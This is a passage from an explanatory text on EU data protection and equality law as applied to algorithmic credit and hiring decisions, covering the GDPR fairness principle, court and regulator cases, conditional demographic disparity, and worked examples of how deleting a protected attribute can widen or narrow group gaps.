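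Other scholars understand fairness as a balance of power and interests. Organisations usually know far more than the people whose data they hold, and they decide almost everything about the processing. Damian Clifford and Jef Ausloos divide the principle into a procedural part, which includes informing people properly, and a "fair balancing" of rights and interests, which concerns outcomes. Both parts apply before the processing starts, for example when the controller chooses a legal basis, and afterwards, when people ask to see, correct or erase their data. Gianclaudio Malgieri puts more weight on effects, arguing that formal compliance isn't enough and that the controller must actually reduce the imbalances that make people vulnerable.

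On this reading, the refusal rates alone don't show whether the credit model is fair. Suppose one feature, the number of years at the current address, causes half the gap, and dropping it would lead to only two extra defaults a year. The lender would find it hard to justify keeping that feature. But if the gap reflects differences in existing debt, and every alternative model approves many people who then default, the balance may favour the lender.

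However, the balance reading doesn't easily account for differences between groups, because it normally weighs one organisation's interests against one person's, and a gap in refusal rates doesn't appear in any one person's file. Two refused applicants with the same score have much the same interest in getting the loan, whichever group they belong to. Kasirzadeh and Clifford report that the French data protection authority, the CNIL, partly avoids this problem by considering collective as well as individual effects.

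Häuselmann and Custers support balancing by citing rulings of the EU's Court of Justice such as *Google Spain* (2014), in which the Court weighed a person's privacy against the public's interest in finding information. These rulings support a broad fairness principle only indirectly, because courts can balance interests under other provisions too. Häuselmann and Custers accept that weighing a company's legitimate interests against a person's rights belongs to lawfulness.

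Häuselmann and Custers propose adding a substantive standard to the procedural rules. It has seven elements. Good faith, the absence of detrimental effects and respect for autonomy come from consumer law, and the ban on abusing a dominant position comes from competition law. The other three are non-discrimination, attention to vulnerable people and accuracy. The standard could therefore cover practices unconnected to a protected attribute. They mention the allegation that Uber charged customers more when their phone batteries were low. The lender that refuses people with Android phones might also have to justify its practice.

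Non-discrimination is the element of fairness most relevant to the credit model. A lender should assess whether its processing is likely to be discriminatory, and a refusal rate twice as high for one ethnic group is an obvious reason to investigate. But Häuselmann and Custers don't say when a gap becomes discrimination, and they accept that detrimental effects are sometimes unavoidable. If "discriminatory" means unlawful under the EU's equality directives, the lender can try to justify the gap, and the fairness principle adds enforcement by a regulator and large fines but no stricter standard. If it means something broader, the lender can't tell which other gaps it covers.

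Philipp Hacker argues that the fairness principle covers discrimination because it would be odd to conclude that a model that discriminates by race processes personal data fairly. Kasirzadeh and Clifford adopt this argument. It is convincing for a model whose effects have no justification, but it doesn't mean that every model with unequal refusal rates is unfair. Michael Butterworth, whom they also discuss, worries that using the fairness principle against collective harms stretches the GDPR too far and thinks new legislation may be necessary. His worry is more serious for harms to dog owners or gamblers, whom equality law doesn't protect, than for harms to ethnic minorities, whom Recital 71 covers explicitly.

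### The European Data Protection Board

Regulators have rejected the reading of fairness as openness. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the national data protection authorities and issues guidance on the GDPR. Its Guidelines 4/2019 on data protection by design and by default, finalised in October 2020, describe fairness as an overarching principle that rules out processing that is "unjustifiably detrimental, unlawfully discriminatory, unexpected or misleading" to the person concerned.

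The guidelines then list 14 elements of fairness. Several, such as autonomy, reasonable expectations and a balance of power, concern the relationship between organisations and individuals. Others apply more directly to the credit model. Controllers must not "unfairly discriminate", they must involve qualified people who can uncover a machine's biases, and they should regularly check their algorithms and adjust them to reduce any bias they find. The Board does not specify how to measure bias or how much is acceptable. It states that the elements are neither exhaustive nor binding.

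The change from "unlawfully discriminatory" in the definition to "unfairly discriminate" in the list may be accidental, but it leaves open whether the Board means to go beyond equality law. Its two examples don't settle the question. In one, a search engine must not nudge users into sharing more data. In the other, a streaming service may give premium subscribers faster customer service, but it must still answer ordinary subscribers' requests about their personal data on time.

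The Board can also make binding decisions when national authorities disagree about a cross-border case. It did so in December 2022 in a dispute over Facebook, which had relied on its contract with users as the legal basis for personalised advertising. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC, 2023) had found that Facebook failed to explain clearly which data it used for which purpose and on what legal basis. The Italian authority wanted a separate finding of unfairness. The DPC refused because it had not investigated fairness and Facebook had not had a chance to respond to a specific allegation.

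The Board sided with the Italian authority. It held that fairness "has an independent meaning" and that examining transparency doesn't remove the need to examine fairness. Users had clicked "Accept" without understanding what they were agreeing to. In a poll that the complainant submitted, at most 2.5% of 1,000 Facebook users understood the request as a contract. The complainant also alleged that Facebook had displayed two fake red dots, suggesting new messages that users could read only after accepting. The Board added that users faced a "take it or leave it" choice, with no comparable service to switch to. It told the Irish authority to find a breach of the fairness principle.

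The resulting fines were €210 million for Facebook and, in a parallel case, €180 million for Instagram, according to the EDPB's *Ireland* (2023). They covered several breaches, so the amounts don't show how much was for unfairness alone.

The Facebook decision is clear authority that fairness and transparency are separate duties, but the two hardly differed on the facts of the case. Most of what the Board considered unfair was confusing or misleading, so a company that had explained everything clearly would have avoided much of the criticism. The main exception was the Board's concern about the imbalance of power.

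A later case also concerned how a company presented choices. In 2023, after another binding decision, the Irish authority found that TikTok had breached the fairness principle in handling the data of children aged 13 to 17, according to the EDPB (2023). Neither case involved unequal outcomes for protected groups, but the Dutch authority fined the country's tax administration in 2021 for discriminatory use of nationality data.

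### The UK regulator

The UK kept the wording of Article 5(1)(a) after leaving the EU, and the ICO has written more than most regulators about how it applies to AI. The ICO distinguishes data protection fairness from "algorithmic fairness", its term for the discrimination risks of AI, and covers technical methods for reducing those risks in a separate annex. Data protection fairness concerns both how an organisation processes data and how the result affects people. A hiring tool with equal selection rates could therefore still be unfair if it secretly analysed applicants' private messages.

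The ICO treats any AI processing that leads to "unjust discrimination between people" as a violation of the fairness principle, which is stricter than a duty to investigate discrimination. A system that makes inferences about people must also be accurate enough. The credit model's gap therefore violates the principle if it is unjust, and the ICO sets no ratio for deciding that.

The ICO's guidance also treats keeping data longer than necessary as unfair. The fairness principle can therefore place conflicting demands on a lender, which needs old decisions to check whether its model disadvantages a group but may have to delete them once it no longer needs them. A lender that wants to monitor its model would do well to specify monitoring as a purpose and set a storage period that fits it. The guidance is under review because of the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act and may change.

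### The Court of Justice on credit scores

The Court of Justice is the final authority on what the GDPR means. Its two main judgments on credit scoring concern automated decisions and access to information, but they also affect how someone could challenge an unfair model.

In *SCHUFA* (2023), a bank had refused a loan to an applicant after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a large German credit agency. The agency disclosed the score and explained in general terms how it calculated scores, but kept the weights of the factors secret. It argued that it only supplied the score and the bank made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, people would have had trouble obtaining information about the decision, because the bank didn't know how the agency had calculated the score and the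 agency denied having decided anything.

Article 22 allows decisions of this kind only when they are necessary for a contract, authorised by legislation or based on the person's explicit consent. The Court added that legislation authorising them must include suitable safeguards. Drawing on Recital 71, it said these include appropriate statistical procedures and measures to prevent discriminatory effects. The recital isn't binding on its own, but it now has some legal effect through Article 22.

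*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) began when a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check, and the customer wanted to know why. The Court held that people in this position are entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complicated formula isn't enough, but it may be enough to explain how far different personal data would have changed the result. A credit agency that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the authority or court, which then decides how much the customer can see.

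A refused applicant might learn from such an explanation that an extra €200 of monthly income would have led to approval, but not that the model refuses their ethnic group twice as often as others. Finding that out takes figures on many applicants, and the explanation covers only one decision. Neither judgment decided whether a gap of this kind breaches Article 5(1)(a).

### Could a fairness metric fill the gap?

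The GDPR sets no disparate impact threshold, so a lender's ratio, whether 0.75 or 0.95, doesn't prove that it has processed data fairly or unfairly. Many software toolkits include the four-fifths rule, but the rule has no standing in the GDPR.

Kasirzadeh and Clifford consider whether a metric from computer science could give the principle definite content. They focus on data protection impact assessments, which Article 35 requires before any processing that is likely to create a high risk to people's rights. An assessment would be a natural place for a lender to record its selection rates, but most of the official guidance they reviewed barely mentioned fairness or left it out.

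They argue that no metric captures the principle, partly because there are too many to choose from. Computer scientists have proposed more than 20 definitions of fairness, some of which conflict, so a controller could choose whichever one its model satisfies. The two-score hiring software, for example, would count as fair because its scores are calibrated, despite its ratio of 0.33.

Metrics are also too narrow because they compare groups, whereas the GDPR principle covers deception, exploitation and abuse of power as well. Facebook could have treated every ethnic group identically and still breached the principle. Fairness also depends on context, and companies will largely judge what is fair themselves until the Court of Justice rules on concrete cases.

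But a duty is hard to enforce if nobody measures compliance. Article 5(2) requires the lender to demonstrate compliance, and it can't demonstrate much about discrimination without comparing how the groups fare. A regulator that wants to impose a fine also needs evidence. Kasirzadeh and Clifford largely accept this. They write that "some kind of concrete quantified metrics" would help to show whether a controller has balanced the interests at stake, and they don't object to using metrics in impact assessments.

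Both arguments can be right if a metric is treated as evidence of unfairness, not its definition. The problem of picking a flattering metric is also easier to solve than they suggest. A regulator could require the lender to choose its measures before testing the model and to report each group's selection and error rates whatever the results. The lender would still have to justify a ratio of 0.75, and it couldn't avoid doing so by publishing only its calibration results.

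## When European law treats a group gap as unlawful

Like the GDPR, the EU's equality directives set no threshold for the disparate impact ratio. But their ban on indirect discrimination includes a test that courts apply in steps to decide whether a gap between groups is lawful.

### The test, applied to overtime pay

KfH, a German dialysis provider, had to pay overtime rates only for work beyond 38.5 hours a week, the normal full-time hours. A part-timer with a 20-hour contract who worked 30 hours therefore got no overtime pay. Two part-time care assistants sued, as Kliemt.blog (2024) recounts. They argued that the rule discriminated against women, because about 85% of KfH's part-timers were women. The Court of Justice ruled on the case in July 2024.

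A court first identifies the rule and checks that it is neutral. The overtime rule is based on hours and applies to both sexes, so it isn't direct discrimination. The directives cover any "provision, criterion or practice", which is broad enough to include a credit model or a single feature in it.

The court then has to decide whether the rule puts one group at a particular disadvantage. The figure of 85% isn't enough to show this, because most of KfH's employees were women. The European Court of Justice says in *Alcampo and Others* (2025) that the best approach is to compare the share of the male workforce that the rule affects with the share of the female workforce that it affects. About 53% of KfH's staff worked part-time, and women made up 68% of the full-timers, so about 58% of the women and 35% of the men worked part-time. The other 42% of the women and 65% of the men escaped the disadvantage,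 a ratio of 0.64.

The German court also asked whether it should look only at the part-timers or at the full-timers as well, according to Grant Thornton's *equal treatment for men and women in employment and occupation*. The Court of Justice answered that a rule can be indirectly discriminatory if it disadvantages a significantly higher percentage of women than men, even when women also make up most of the full-timers, who benefit from it.

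An employer can justify the gap if it has a legitimate aim and its means are appropriate and necessary. KfH's rule had two possible aims, to discourage employers from overloading staff with overtime and to avoid treating full-timers worse than part-timers. The Court rejected both. The rule made it cheaper to give extra hours to part-timers, which works against the first aim. Avoiding defaults is clearly a legitimate aim for a lender, so the dispute would be about whether the model is necessary to achieve it.

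Once the claimant establishes facts from which a court may presume discrimination, the burden of proof shifts to the defendant, who must prove that there was none. This favours claimants more than the last step of the American test does, because the defendant has to show that its rule was necessary.

### Which attributes, and where

The test is nearly the same in each directive, but the directives cover different attributes and sectors:

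| Directive | Protected attribute | Main sectors |
|---|---|---|
| 2000/43 | Racial or ethnic origin | Work, education, social protection, healthcare, goods and services including housing |
| 2000/78 | Religion or belief, disability, age, sexual orientation | Work and vocational training |
| 2004/113 | Sex | Goods and services |
| 2006/54 | Sex | Work, including occupational pensions |
| 79/7 | Sex | State social security |

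A lender whose model refuses older applicants more often therefore has nothing to justify under these directives. Nationality isn't on the list at all.

A claimant doesn't always have to belong to the protected group. In September 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union extended protection against indirect discrimination at work to parents of disabled children, according to its *Discrimination at work* (2025). The claimant was a station operator who had repeatedly asked for fixed hours to care for her son. An employer that compared outcomes only for disabled and non-disabled staff would have counted her as non-disabled, even though the protection extends to parents like her.

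### Seymour-Smith and the missing threshold

The best-known ruling on how large a gap must be concerns two British women, Nicole Seymour-Smith and Laura Perez, whose employers dismissed them in 1991 after about 15 months. In 1985 the British government had extended to all employers a rule requiring two years in a job before an employee could claim compensation for unfair dismissal. Women changed jobs or left work more often than men, so a smaller share of them met the condition (68.9% in 1985, compared with 77.4% of men).

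The ratio of these rates is 0.89, which is above the American four-fifths threshold. But 31.1% of women and 22.6% of men failed the condition, so women failed it about 1.4 times as often. Dividing the lower failure rate by the higher gives 0.73, which is below the threshold.

The European Court of Justice's *Regina v Secretary of State for Employment, ex parte Nicole Seymour-Smith* (1999) records three proposed tests. The two women argued that anything more than a minimal difference should count if the statistics were reliable and covered the whole workforce. The British government wanted to require a markedly different impact. The European Commission proposed a test of statistical significance, which would almost certainly have favoured the women, because a gap of 8.5 percentage points is very large for a national labour force survey.

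The Court adopted none of these as its formula. It told the national court to ask whether a "considerably smaller percentage" of women than men could meet the condition. On their face, the 1985 figures didn't show this. The Court added that a smaller gap could also be enough if it was persistent and relatively constant over a long period. It set no minimum for either test and left the conclusion to the British judges.

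The case went back to the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, which had figures for nine years. Some of them are below, with the ratios worked out:

| Year | Men who qualified | Women who qualified | Ratio of qualifying rates | Women's failure rate divided by men's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 77.4% | 68.9% | 0.89 | 1.38 |
| 1989 | 72.0% | 63.8% | 0.89 | 1.29 |
| 1991 | 74.5% | 67.4% | 0.90 | 1.28 |
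| 1993 | 78.4% | 74.1% | 0.95 | 1.20 |

In *Secretary of State For Employment, Ex Parte Seymour Smith and Another* (2000), the House of Lords judges split three to two over these agreed figures. Lord Nicholls, for the majority, placed the case in "borderline country" but held that a gap this constant over seven years showed a considerably greater impact on women. Lord Slynn disagreed. He thought it would be odd to find no discrimination in 1985 but find it in 1991, when women were doing slightly better. Lord Nicholls left open whether courts should also compare the people who fail a condition, because the result didn't depend on it.

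The women still lost, because the majority found the rule justified. The government wanted to encourage recruitment, and the Court of Justice had accepted this as a legitimate aim while warning that "mere generalisations" about it weren't enough. The government's evidence was reports in which small percentages of employers said unfair dismissal law might put them off hiring, and nothing showed that the longer period had created jobs. Lord Nicholls thought this was just enough for a government making social policy. A private lender could not count on the same leniency, since it isn't making social policy and it has its own repayment records.

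Lord Nicholls also said that a lawful rule can become unlawful if its expected benefits don't appear, and that a government must monitor a rule that turns out to burden women more. The greater the disparity, the more diligence the court will expect. If the same reasoning applied to a lender, its original justification for its model might not remain valid.

*Seymour-Smith* was an equal pay case under the EC Treaty, and the Court has since interpreted "particular disadvantage" in the directives without requiring a very large gap. In 2015 it considered a Bulgarian electricity company that had installed meters six or seven metres up in mainly Roma districts and at a normal height elsewhere. The Court said that a disadvantage need not be serious, obvious or particularly significant to count. It still uses phrases such as "significantly greater proportion" without giving a number. A European lender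 with a ratio of 0.85 therefore can't assume that the gap is lawful.

### Statistics about the wrong people, and statistics nobody has

The claimant in *Alcampo* was a supermarket cashier in Spain who had halved her working hours to look after a child. An accident at work left her unable to do her job, and the state calculated her pension from her reduced salary. She received €8,341 a year and argued that her pension should be based on full-time pay of €16,236. Her statistics looked strong, since 90% of the 224,513 workers who had reduced their hours under the Spanish scheme from 2020 to 2022 were women.

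The European Court of Justice decided in April 2025 that the figures did not prove a particular disadvantage. The pension rule applied to people who had cut their hours for any reason, not only to care for children. It hurt them only if they had a disabling accident while working reduced hours, and apparently only from the third year, because the state topped up contributions for the first two. The figures therefore described a large group, most of whom the rule would never hurt. The figures also did not include the share of all men and the share of all women whom the rule disadvantaged.

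This standard is hard to meet for someone challenging a credit model. Showing that most part-timers are women and that the model scores part-timers lower may not be enough if the model also uses many other factors. The claimant needs to know whom the lender refused, but the lender holds those records.

Galina Meister, a Russian-born systems engineer, applied twice to a German company, Speech Design, for a job as a software developer. The company rejected her both times without an interview or an explanation. Meister suspected discrimination based on her sex, age and ethnic origin, and asked to see the file of the person who got the job.

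In *Galina Meister v Speech Design Carrier Systems GmbH* (2012), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that EU law gave Meister, a rejected job applicant, no right to know whether the employer had hired someone else. However, a national court may count an employer's refusal to give any information among the facts that point to discrimination. It could also consider that Speech Design didn't dispute Meister's qualifications and had not invited her to an interview. The ruling modestly helped claimants in general, but Germany's Federal Labour Court dismissed Meister's own claim in 2013.

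Austrian law let universities keep part-time staff on a series of fixed-term contracts for longer than full-time staff. Minoo Schuch-Ghannadan, a researcher at the Medical University of Vienna, argued that this disadvantaged women. She didn't have the university's own figures, so she used statistics for the whole Austrian labour market, according to training slides from ERA, the Academy of European Law. In 2019 the Court of Justice accepted this kind of evidence where a claimant can get more precise data only with difficulty or not at all.

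The Court held that the Austrian rule could discriminate indirectly against women (Kager, 2020, *An undefined number of consecutive fixed-term contracts*). Back in Austria, the university argued that the longer limit helped part-timers plan their careers. According to the Austrian legal database JUSLINE, the trial court found no evidence of this benefit and ruled for Schuch-Ghannadan, and the appeal court agreed.

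*Alcampo* and *Schuch-Ghannadan* are somewhat hard to reconcile. In both cases a woman used national figures about working hours to challenge a rule that affected a smaller group. One difference is that the Austrian limit applied to part-time university staff because they were part-time, whereas the Spanish rule took effect only after an accident. A claimant's figures probably have to cover the kind of people the rule affects, but don't have to be precise.

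Courts can also hold secrecy against a defendant. In the *Danfoss* case of 1989, the Court of Justice held that if employees couldn't understand a pay system and women earned less on average, the employer had to prove that the system didn't discriminate. In a more recent Dutch case, officials visited a man's home after a risk model selected his address for investigation of possible benefit fraud. He suspected discrimination. The appeal court couldn't assess how the model had picked him, which meant nobody could refute his suspicion, so it ruled the home visits unlawful.

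None of this settles what happens to a lender that deleted its applicants' ethnic origin or never recorded it. Meister asked for information that the company had and wouldn't disclose, but a lender without group data isn't withholding any, and it can say that Article 9 of the GDPR restricted it from collecting the data.

### Can software apply this test?

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020) argue in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* that software cannot settle what counts as fair under EU law. To test a model automatically, a programmer has to fix in advance which groups to compare, which measure to use and how large a gap is acceptable. EU judges decide these things case by case, and their decisions may depend on the type of harm, whether the group is a minority and the country's history of discrimination. Any threshold in software would therefore transfer a decision from the courts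 to the developers. Wachter and her co-authors think that the law is deliberately flexible and that this is mostly good.

They also see two dangers in it. One is the familiar one that companies can pick a measure that makes them look good. The other is that discrimination law has relied heavily on people noticing that something is wrong, for instance when an interviewer makes a hostile remark. An applicant rejected by a model gets no such signal and may never learn that others fared better.

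*Seymour-Smith* supports the argument about judgment rather well, since five judges had the same undisputed figures and couldn't agree. But the argument applies only to the verdict. A computer could have calculated every number in the table above, and Wachter and her co-authors want courts to receive such numbers in a standard form.

### Conditional demographic disparity

The statistic they propose is *conditional demographic disparity* (CDD). It builds on a simpler one, demographic disparity, which for women is

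DD = women's share of the people rejected − women's share of the people selected

If women make up 48% of the rejected and 29% of the selected, DD is 19 points. It is zero exactly when both sexes have the same selection rate. CDD makes the same comparison among people who are alike in some relevant respect, such as the job they applied for. Amazon's SageMaker Clarify, a tool that checks models for bias, combines the results into one figure by averaging them, weighted by the number of people in each subgroup:

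CDD = Σ (nᵢ/n) × DDᵢ

where nᵢ is the number of people in subgroup i, n is the total and DDᵢ is the disparity in that subgroup.

Take again the employer that selects 120 of 400 women and 300 of 600 men, a ratio of 0.60. Suppose that it has two departments:

| Department | Men selected | Women selected | Women's share of the rejected | Women's share of the selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 270 of 450 (60%) | 60 of 100 (60%) | 18% | 18% |
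| Legal | 30 of 150 (20%) | 60 of 300 (20%) | 67% | 67% |
| Both | 300 of 600 (50%) | 120 of 400 (30%) | 48% | 29% |

Women's overall selection rate is 20 points lower than men's, but the rates are equal within each department, so CDD is zero. The overall gap arises because three-quarters of the women applied to the legal department, which rejects most applicants of either sex, while three-quarters of the men applied to sales. If sales had selected 65 of its 100 women and legal 66 of its 300, women would have had the higher selection rate in both departments but a lower rate overall, 33% against 50% for men. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

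DD depends on the size of the group as well as on how the employer treats it. If 20 of 1,000 applicants belong to a minority, and the employer selects 25% of them and 50% of everyone else, the disparate impact ratio is 0.50 but DD is only 2 percentage points. CDD is a weighted average, so a department that favours men can cancel out one that favours women. Anyone who uses CDD should also look at each department's result.

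A more basic objection is that the choice of subgroups can make discrimination look justified. Comparing men and women within departments makes sense if people freely chose where to apply. But if a recruiter steered women towards the legal department, the split between departments would be part of the discrimination, and conditional demographic disparity (CDD) would hide it.

In the dialysis case, CDD would have been zero if KfH had divided its staff into full-timers and part-timers before comparing men with women. The overtime rule treats both sexes identically within each category, so the women would have had no case. CDD will likewise be zero for any neutral rule if one conditions on the feature that the rule uses. A lender with hundreds of features could probably find a combination to condition on that removes most of its gap.

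Wachter and colleagues reply, in effect, that a judge, rather than the lender or its software, should decide what the figures mean and whether a remaining gap is unlawful. They offer CDD as a baseline for "assessment (but not interpretation)". This is a fair answer for cases that reach a court, but most audits never do, and the company will then normally choose the subgroups itself. The directives suggest a remedy, because they make the defendant prove its justification. An auditor could report the overall gap first and accept a breakdown by department, debt or anything else only if the company can show why that factor should count.

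### Cases about algorithms

Proving discrimination does not always require statistics. Svea Ekonomi, a credit company in Finland, refused a man credit for online purchases because of a score that used his sex, age, first language and place of residence. Men got fewer points than women, and Finnish speakers fewer than Swedish speakers. Finland's Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal found direct discrimination. It could see the unequal treatment in the scoring method, so it did not need to compare refusal rates.

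In December 2020, a court in Bologna likewise found indirect discrimination based on how a system worked, in this case the delivery company Deliveroo's ranking of its riders. Deliveroo ranked riders by their reliability and their availability at busy times, and let those with better rankings book shifts first. Riders who missed a shift or cancelled late dropped in the ranking, whether the reason was laziness, illness or a strike. The court held that this put riders who took part in strikes at a particular disadvantage. It treated union activity as a matter of personal belief, which Italian discrimination law protects.

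By contrast, measured differences were central to a complaint about Facebook's job advertisements. The campaign group Global Witness placed advertisements without targeting either sex and recorded who saw them. Facebook showed jobs such as receptionist mostly to women and jobs such as mechanic mostly to men. In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, whose rulings aren't binding, found that Facebook's owner, Meta, had indirectly discriminated by sex and had not justified it.

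Buchheister (2025), in *The Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*, concludes that the GDPR offers some but not comprehensive protection against discriminatory AI. Three well-known decisions suggest that this is because data protection authorities can punish careless or unjustified use of data without showing that any group did worse, so they seldom need to measure a gap between groups.

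In 2021 the Italian data protection authority, the Garante, fined the delivery company Foodinho, owned by Spain's Glovo, €2.6 million. Foodinho had about 19,000 riders in Italy and scored them partly on ratings from customers and restaurants. Riders with low scores had less access to shifts. The Garante found that Foodinho had not properly explained the system, checked that its results were accurate, or given riders an adequate way to contest a decision or reach a human. It ordered the company to prevent discriminatory use of the ratings, since customers may mark down a rider for an accent or skin colour. But it imposed the fine for missing safeguards and information, and did not compare the scores of different groups. In November 2024 it fined Foodinho another €5 million, again without relying on a measured gap between groups. That decision covered more than 35,000 riders, and its findings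 included the use of facial recognition and the sharing of riders' locations with other companies.

The Dutch childcare benefits case was about discrimination from the start. The tax administration had wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud and demanded large repayments, which ruined many families. In 2021 the Dutch data protection authority fined it €2.75 million for three practices. The administration had kept records of Dutch applicants' second nationalities that it should have deleted years earlier, and in 2018 it still held them for about 1.4 million people. It had also used nationality when looking for organised fraud, and had used whether an applicant was Dutch as an indicator in a model that selected applications for checks.

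The authority found the use of nationality discriminatory and therefore a breach of the fairness principle. The administration didn't need to know an applicant's nationality for these purposes, so it had no justification for distinguishing by it. The authority didn't have to calculate how often the model selected Dutch and foreign applicants. This reasoning is close to that used for direct discrimination, although the EU equality directives don't cover nationality.

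In 2022 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights used figures from the national statistics office and found that the administration had selected parents of foreign origin for checks disproportionately often. The Institute considered this enough to presume discrimination, so in individual complaints the administration would have to prove that it had not discriminated against the parent.

The student grant case comes closest to the directives' test. DUO, the Dutch agency that pays student grants, gave students more money if they lived away from their parents, and used a risk profile to help decide whose address to check. The profile gave students a higher risk score if they attended a vocational college, were young or lived close to their parents. Journalists reported in 2023 that most of the students DUO accused of fraud seemed to have a migration background.

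DUO didn't know its students' migration background, so it couldn't check this from its own files. The national statistics office provided Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit, with aggregate statistics on the origins of more than 300,000 students. Algorithm Audit could then compare groups without learning any individual student's origins. It found that students with a non-European migration background had received high risk scores and been checked disproportionately often.

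The government apologised in March 2024, and in November it set aside €61 million to compensate more than 10,000 students. The same month, the Dutch data protection authority concluded that DUO's selection of students had been discriminatory, which made its processing of their data unlawful. The measured gap was already public, but the authority mainly criticised DUO for distinguishing between students by education, age and distance without an objective justification. The profile did not include nationality or ethnic origin.

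## Deleting the protected attribute: when it widens the gap and when it narrows it

Leaving the protected attribute out of a model's inputs, known as unawareness, is the simplest privacy step an organisation can take. It narrows the gap between groups in some cases and makes it much wider in others. Many people expect it to make decisions fairer, but it didn't protect students from discrimination at DUO.

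### A lender that deletes sex

A lender has 300 applicants, and its model uses only their sex and the length of their work history. The numbers are invented:

| Group | Work history | Applicants | Share who repay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | Short | 60 | 70% |
| Women | Long | 40 | 90% |
| Men | Short | 40 | 50% |
| Men | Long | 160 | 80% |

The lender approves anyone whose predicted chance of repaying is at least 65%, the break-even point if a repaid loan earns €700 and a default loses €1,300. It therefore approves all the women and 80% of the men, the 160 with long histories.

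The lender then deletes the column for sex, so the model has to make one prediction for everyone with a short history. Of these 100 people, 42 women and 20 men would repay, which is 62%, so the lender refuses them all. It now approves 40% of the women and still 80% of the men, a disparate impact ratio of 0.50. No man gains from the change, and the lender's earnings fall from €74,000 to €68,000.

Although women are the majority of the applicants with short histories, the men's poor repayment record pulls the shared prediction just below the cut-off. With a cut-off of 60%, the same deletion would have led the lender to approve everyone.

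### A biased label and a proxy

Deletion works much better for an employer whose managers were prejudiced. Suppose 200 women and 200 men applied in the past, and half of each group were qualified. The managers hired 80 of the 100 qualified men, 40 of the 100 equally qualified women, and nobody else. The employer trains a model on these decisions. New applicants resemble the old ones, and the employer shortlists those whose predicted chance of being hired is at least 50%.

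If the model is given each applicant's sex, it predicts 80% for qualified men and 40% for qualified women. The employer then shortlists half the men and no women, which is worse than what the managers did. Without that information, the model predicts 60% for every qualified applicant, so the employer shortlists half of each sex and the ratio is 1.

This works only because nothing else in the records distinguishes women from men. Suppose the records also show that 70 of the qualified women and 10 of the qualified men once worked part-time, which has no bearing on their ability. The managers hired 36 of these 80 people, or 45%, and 84 of the other 120, or 70%. The model learns to reject people who have worked part-time, even if no manager cared about it. The employer then shortlists the other 30 women and 90 men, and the ratio falls to 0.33.

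A weaker proxy may do no harm. If only 40 of the qualified women and 20 of the qualified men had worked part-time, the prediction for them would be 53%, and the employer would still shortlist everyone who was qualified. But if the employer had only 100 places and gave them to the applicants with the highest predictions, it would choose from the 60 women and 80 men who had never worked part-time, and the ratio would be about 0.75.

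### What determines the direction

Without the attribute, the best prediction for people with features x is a weighted average of the predictions for women and men:

P(Y = 1 | x) = P(woman | x) × P(Y = 1 | x, woman) + P(man | x) × P(Y = 1 | x, man)

Deleting gender therefore lowers women's scores where women in the data did better than men with the same features, and raises them where women did worse. Women with short work histories repaid more often than similar men, so their scores fell. The managers' decisions made qualified women look worse than they were, so those women's scores rose. The formula is the same whether the difference is real or comes from biased labels.

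The weights show how strong the proxies are. If the remaining features reveal everyone's sex, one weight is 1 and the other is 0, and deleting the sex column changes nothing. Coarsening those features, for example by shortening postcodes, changes the weights.

Whether the gap widens also depends on which group was ahead to begin with. Andreeva and Matuszyk (2019), in *The law of equal opportunities or unintended consequences?*, studied about 79,000 car loans that a bank in an EU country issued between 2003 and 2009. Women were slightly more than a quarter of the borrowers, and 1.3% of them defaulted, compared with 1.8% of the men. The researchers built one credit model with sex and one without, and simulated the bank's decisions. They compared unmarried customers, because husbands often apply on behalf of married women. With a cut-off that refuses 60% of these customers, the results were:

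| Model | Women refused | Men refused | Men's approval rate divided by women's |
|---|---|---|---|
| With sex | 45% | 71% | 0.53 |
| Without sex | 54% | 65% | 0.76 |

Deleting sex from the data made it harder for women to get a loan but narrowed the gap between women's and men's acceptance rates. The ratio therefore improved, but Andreeva and Matuszyk think the result is unfair to women, because the law stops them from benefiting from being better credit risks. The deletion would make little difference to the bank, since the models with and without sex predicted default about equally well. Also removing features associated with sex, such as occupation and marital status, significantly reduced accuracy.

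### Omitted-variable bias

Statisticians have a name for what happens to the features that remain. *Omitted-variable bias* is the error in a feature's estimated effect when the model leaves out something related both to that feature and to the outcome. Suppose that pay depends on years of education, x, and on whether someone belongs to a minority, s, which is 1 for members and 0 for everyone else:

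pay = b₀ + b₁x + βs + random error

If an analyst leaves out s and fits a straight line to pay and education, the estimated effect of a year of education is, on average,

b₁ + β × Cov(x, s)/Var(x)

The covariance, Cov(x, s), measures how education and minority membership vary together, and the variance, Var(x), measures how much education varies. The second term is zero only if education is uncorrelated with minority membership or β is zero.

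For example, suppose a year of education raises pay by €2,000, employers underpay the minority by €5,000, and the two groups are equally large. Half the majority has 12 years of education and half has 16, while half the minority has 10 and half has 14. The covariance between education and minority membership is −0.5 and the variance of education is 5, so a regression without the protected attribute estimates the value of a year of education at €2,500. This is too high because the minority has less education and is also underpaid.

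The majority earns €9,000 more on average, and education accounts for only €4,000 of this. The model without s predicts a gap of €5,000. Deleting the attribute therefore removes €4,000 of the €5,000 unjust penalty, but the other €1,000 remains because the model overstates how much education raises pay.

Removing the rest requires using the attribute. An analyst can estimate the model with s included, which gives the correct €2,000 per year of education, and then give everyone the same average value of s when making predictions, which gives a predicted gap of €4,000. Pope and Sydnor proposed this method in 2011, as Aseervatham, Lex and Spindler (2014) explain in *How do unisex rating regulations affect gender differences in insurance premiums?* It predicts less accurately than dropping the attribute, because the proxies no longer carry any of the attribute's effect. A company that cares only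 about accuracy will therefore prefer to drop the attribute.

### Lending under three sets of rules

Kelley, Ovchinnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Antidiscrimination Laws, Artificial Intelligence, and Gender Bias*, simulated how different countries' rules would affect the same lender. They trained models on a large public data set of non-mortgage loans from Home Credit, an international lender. Singapore lets lenders collect applicants' sex and use it in their models. Canada and EU countries let lenders collect it but not use it as a feature in individual lending decisions. The US prohibits both for non-mortgage loans.

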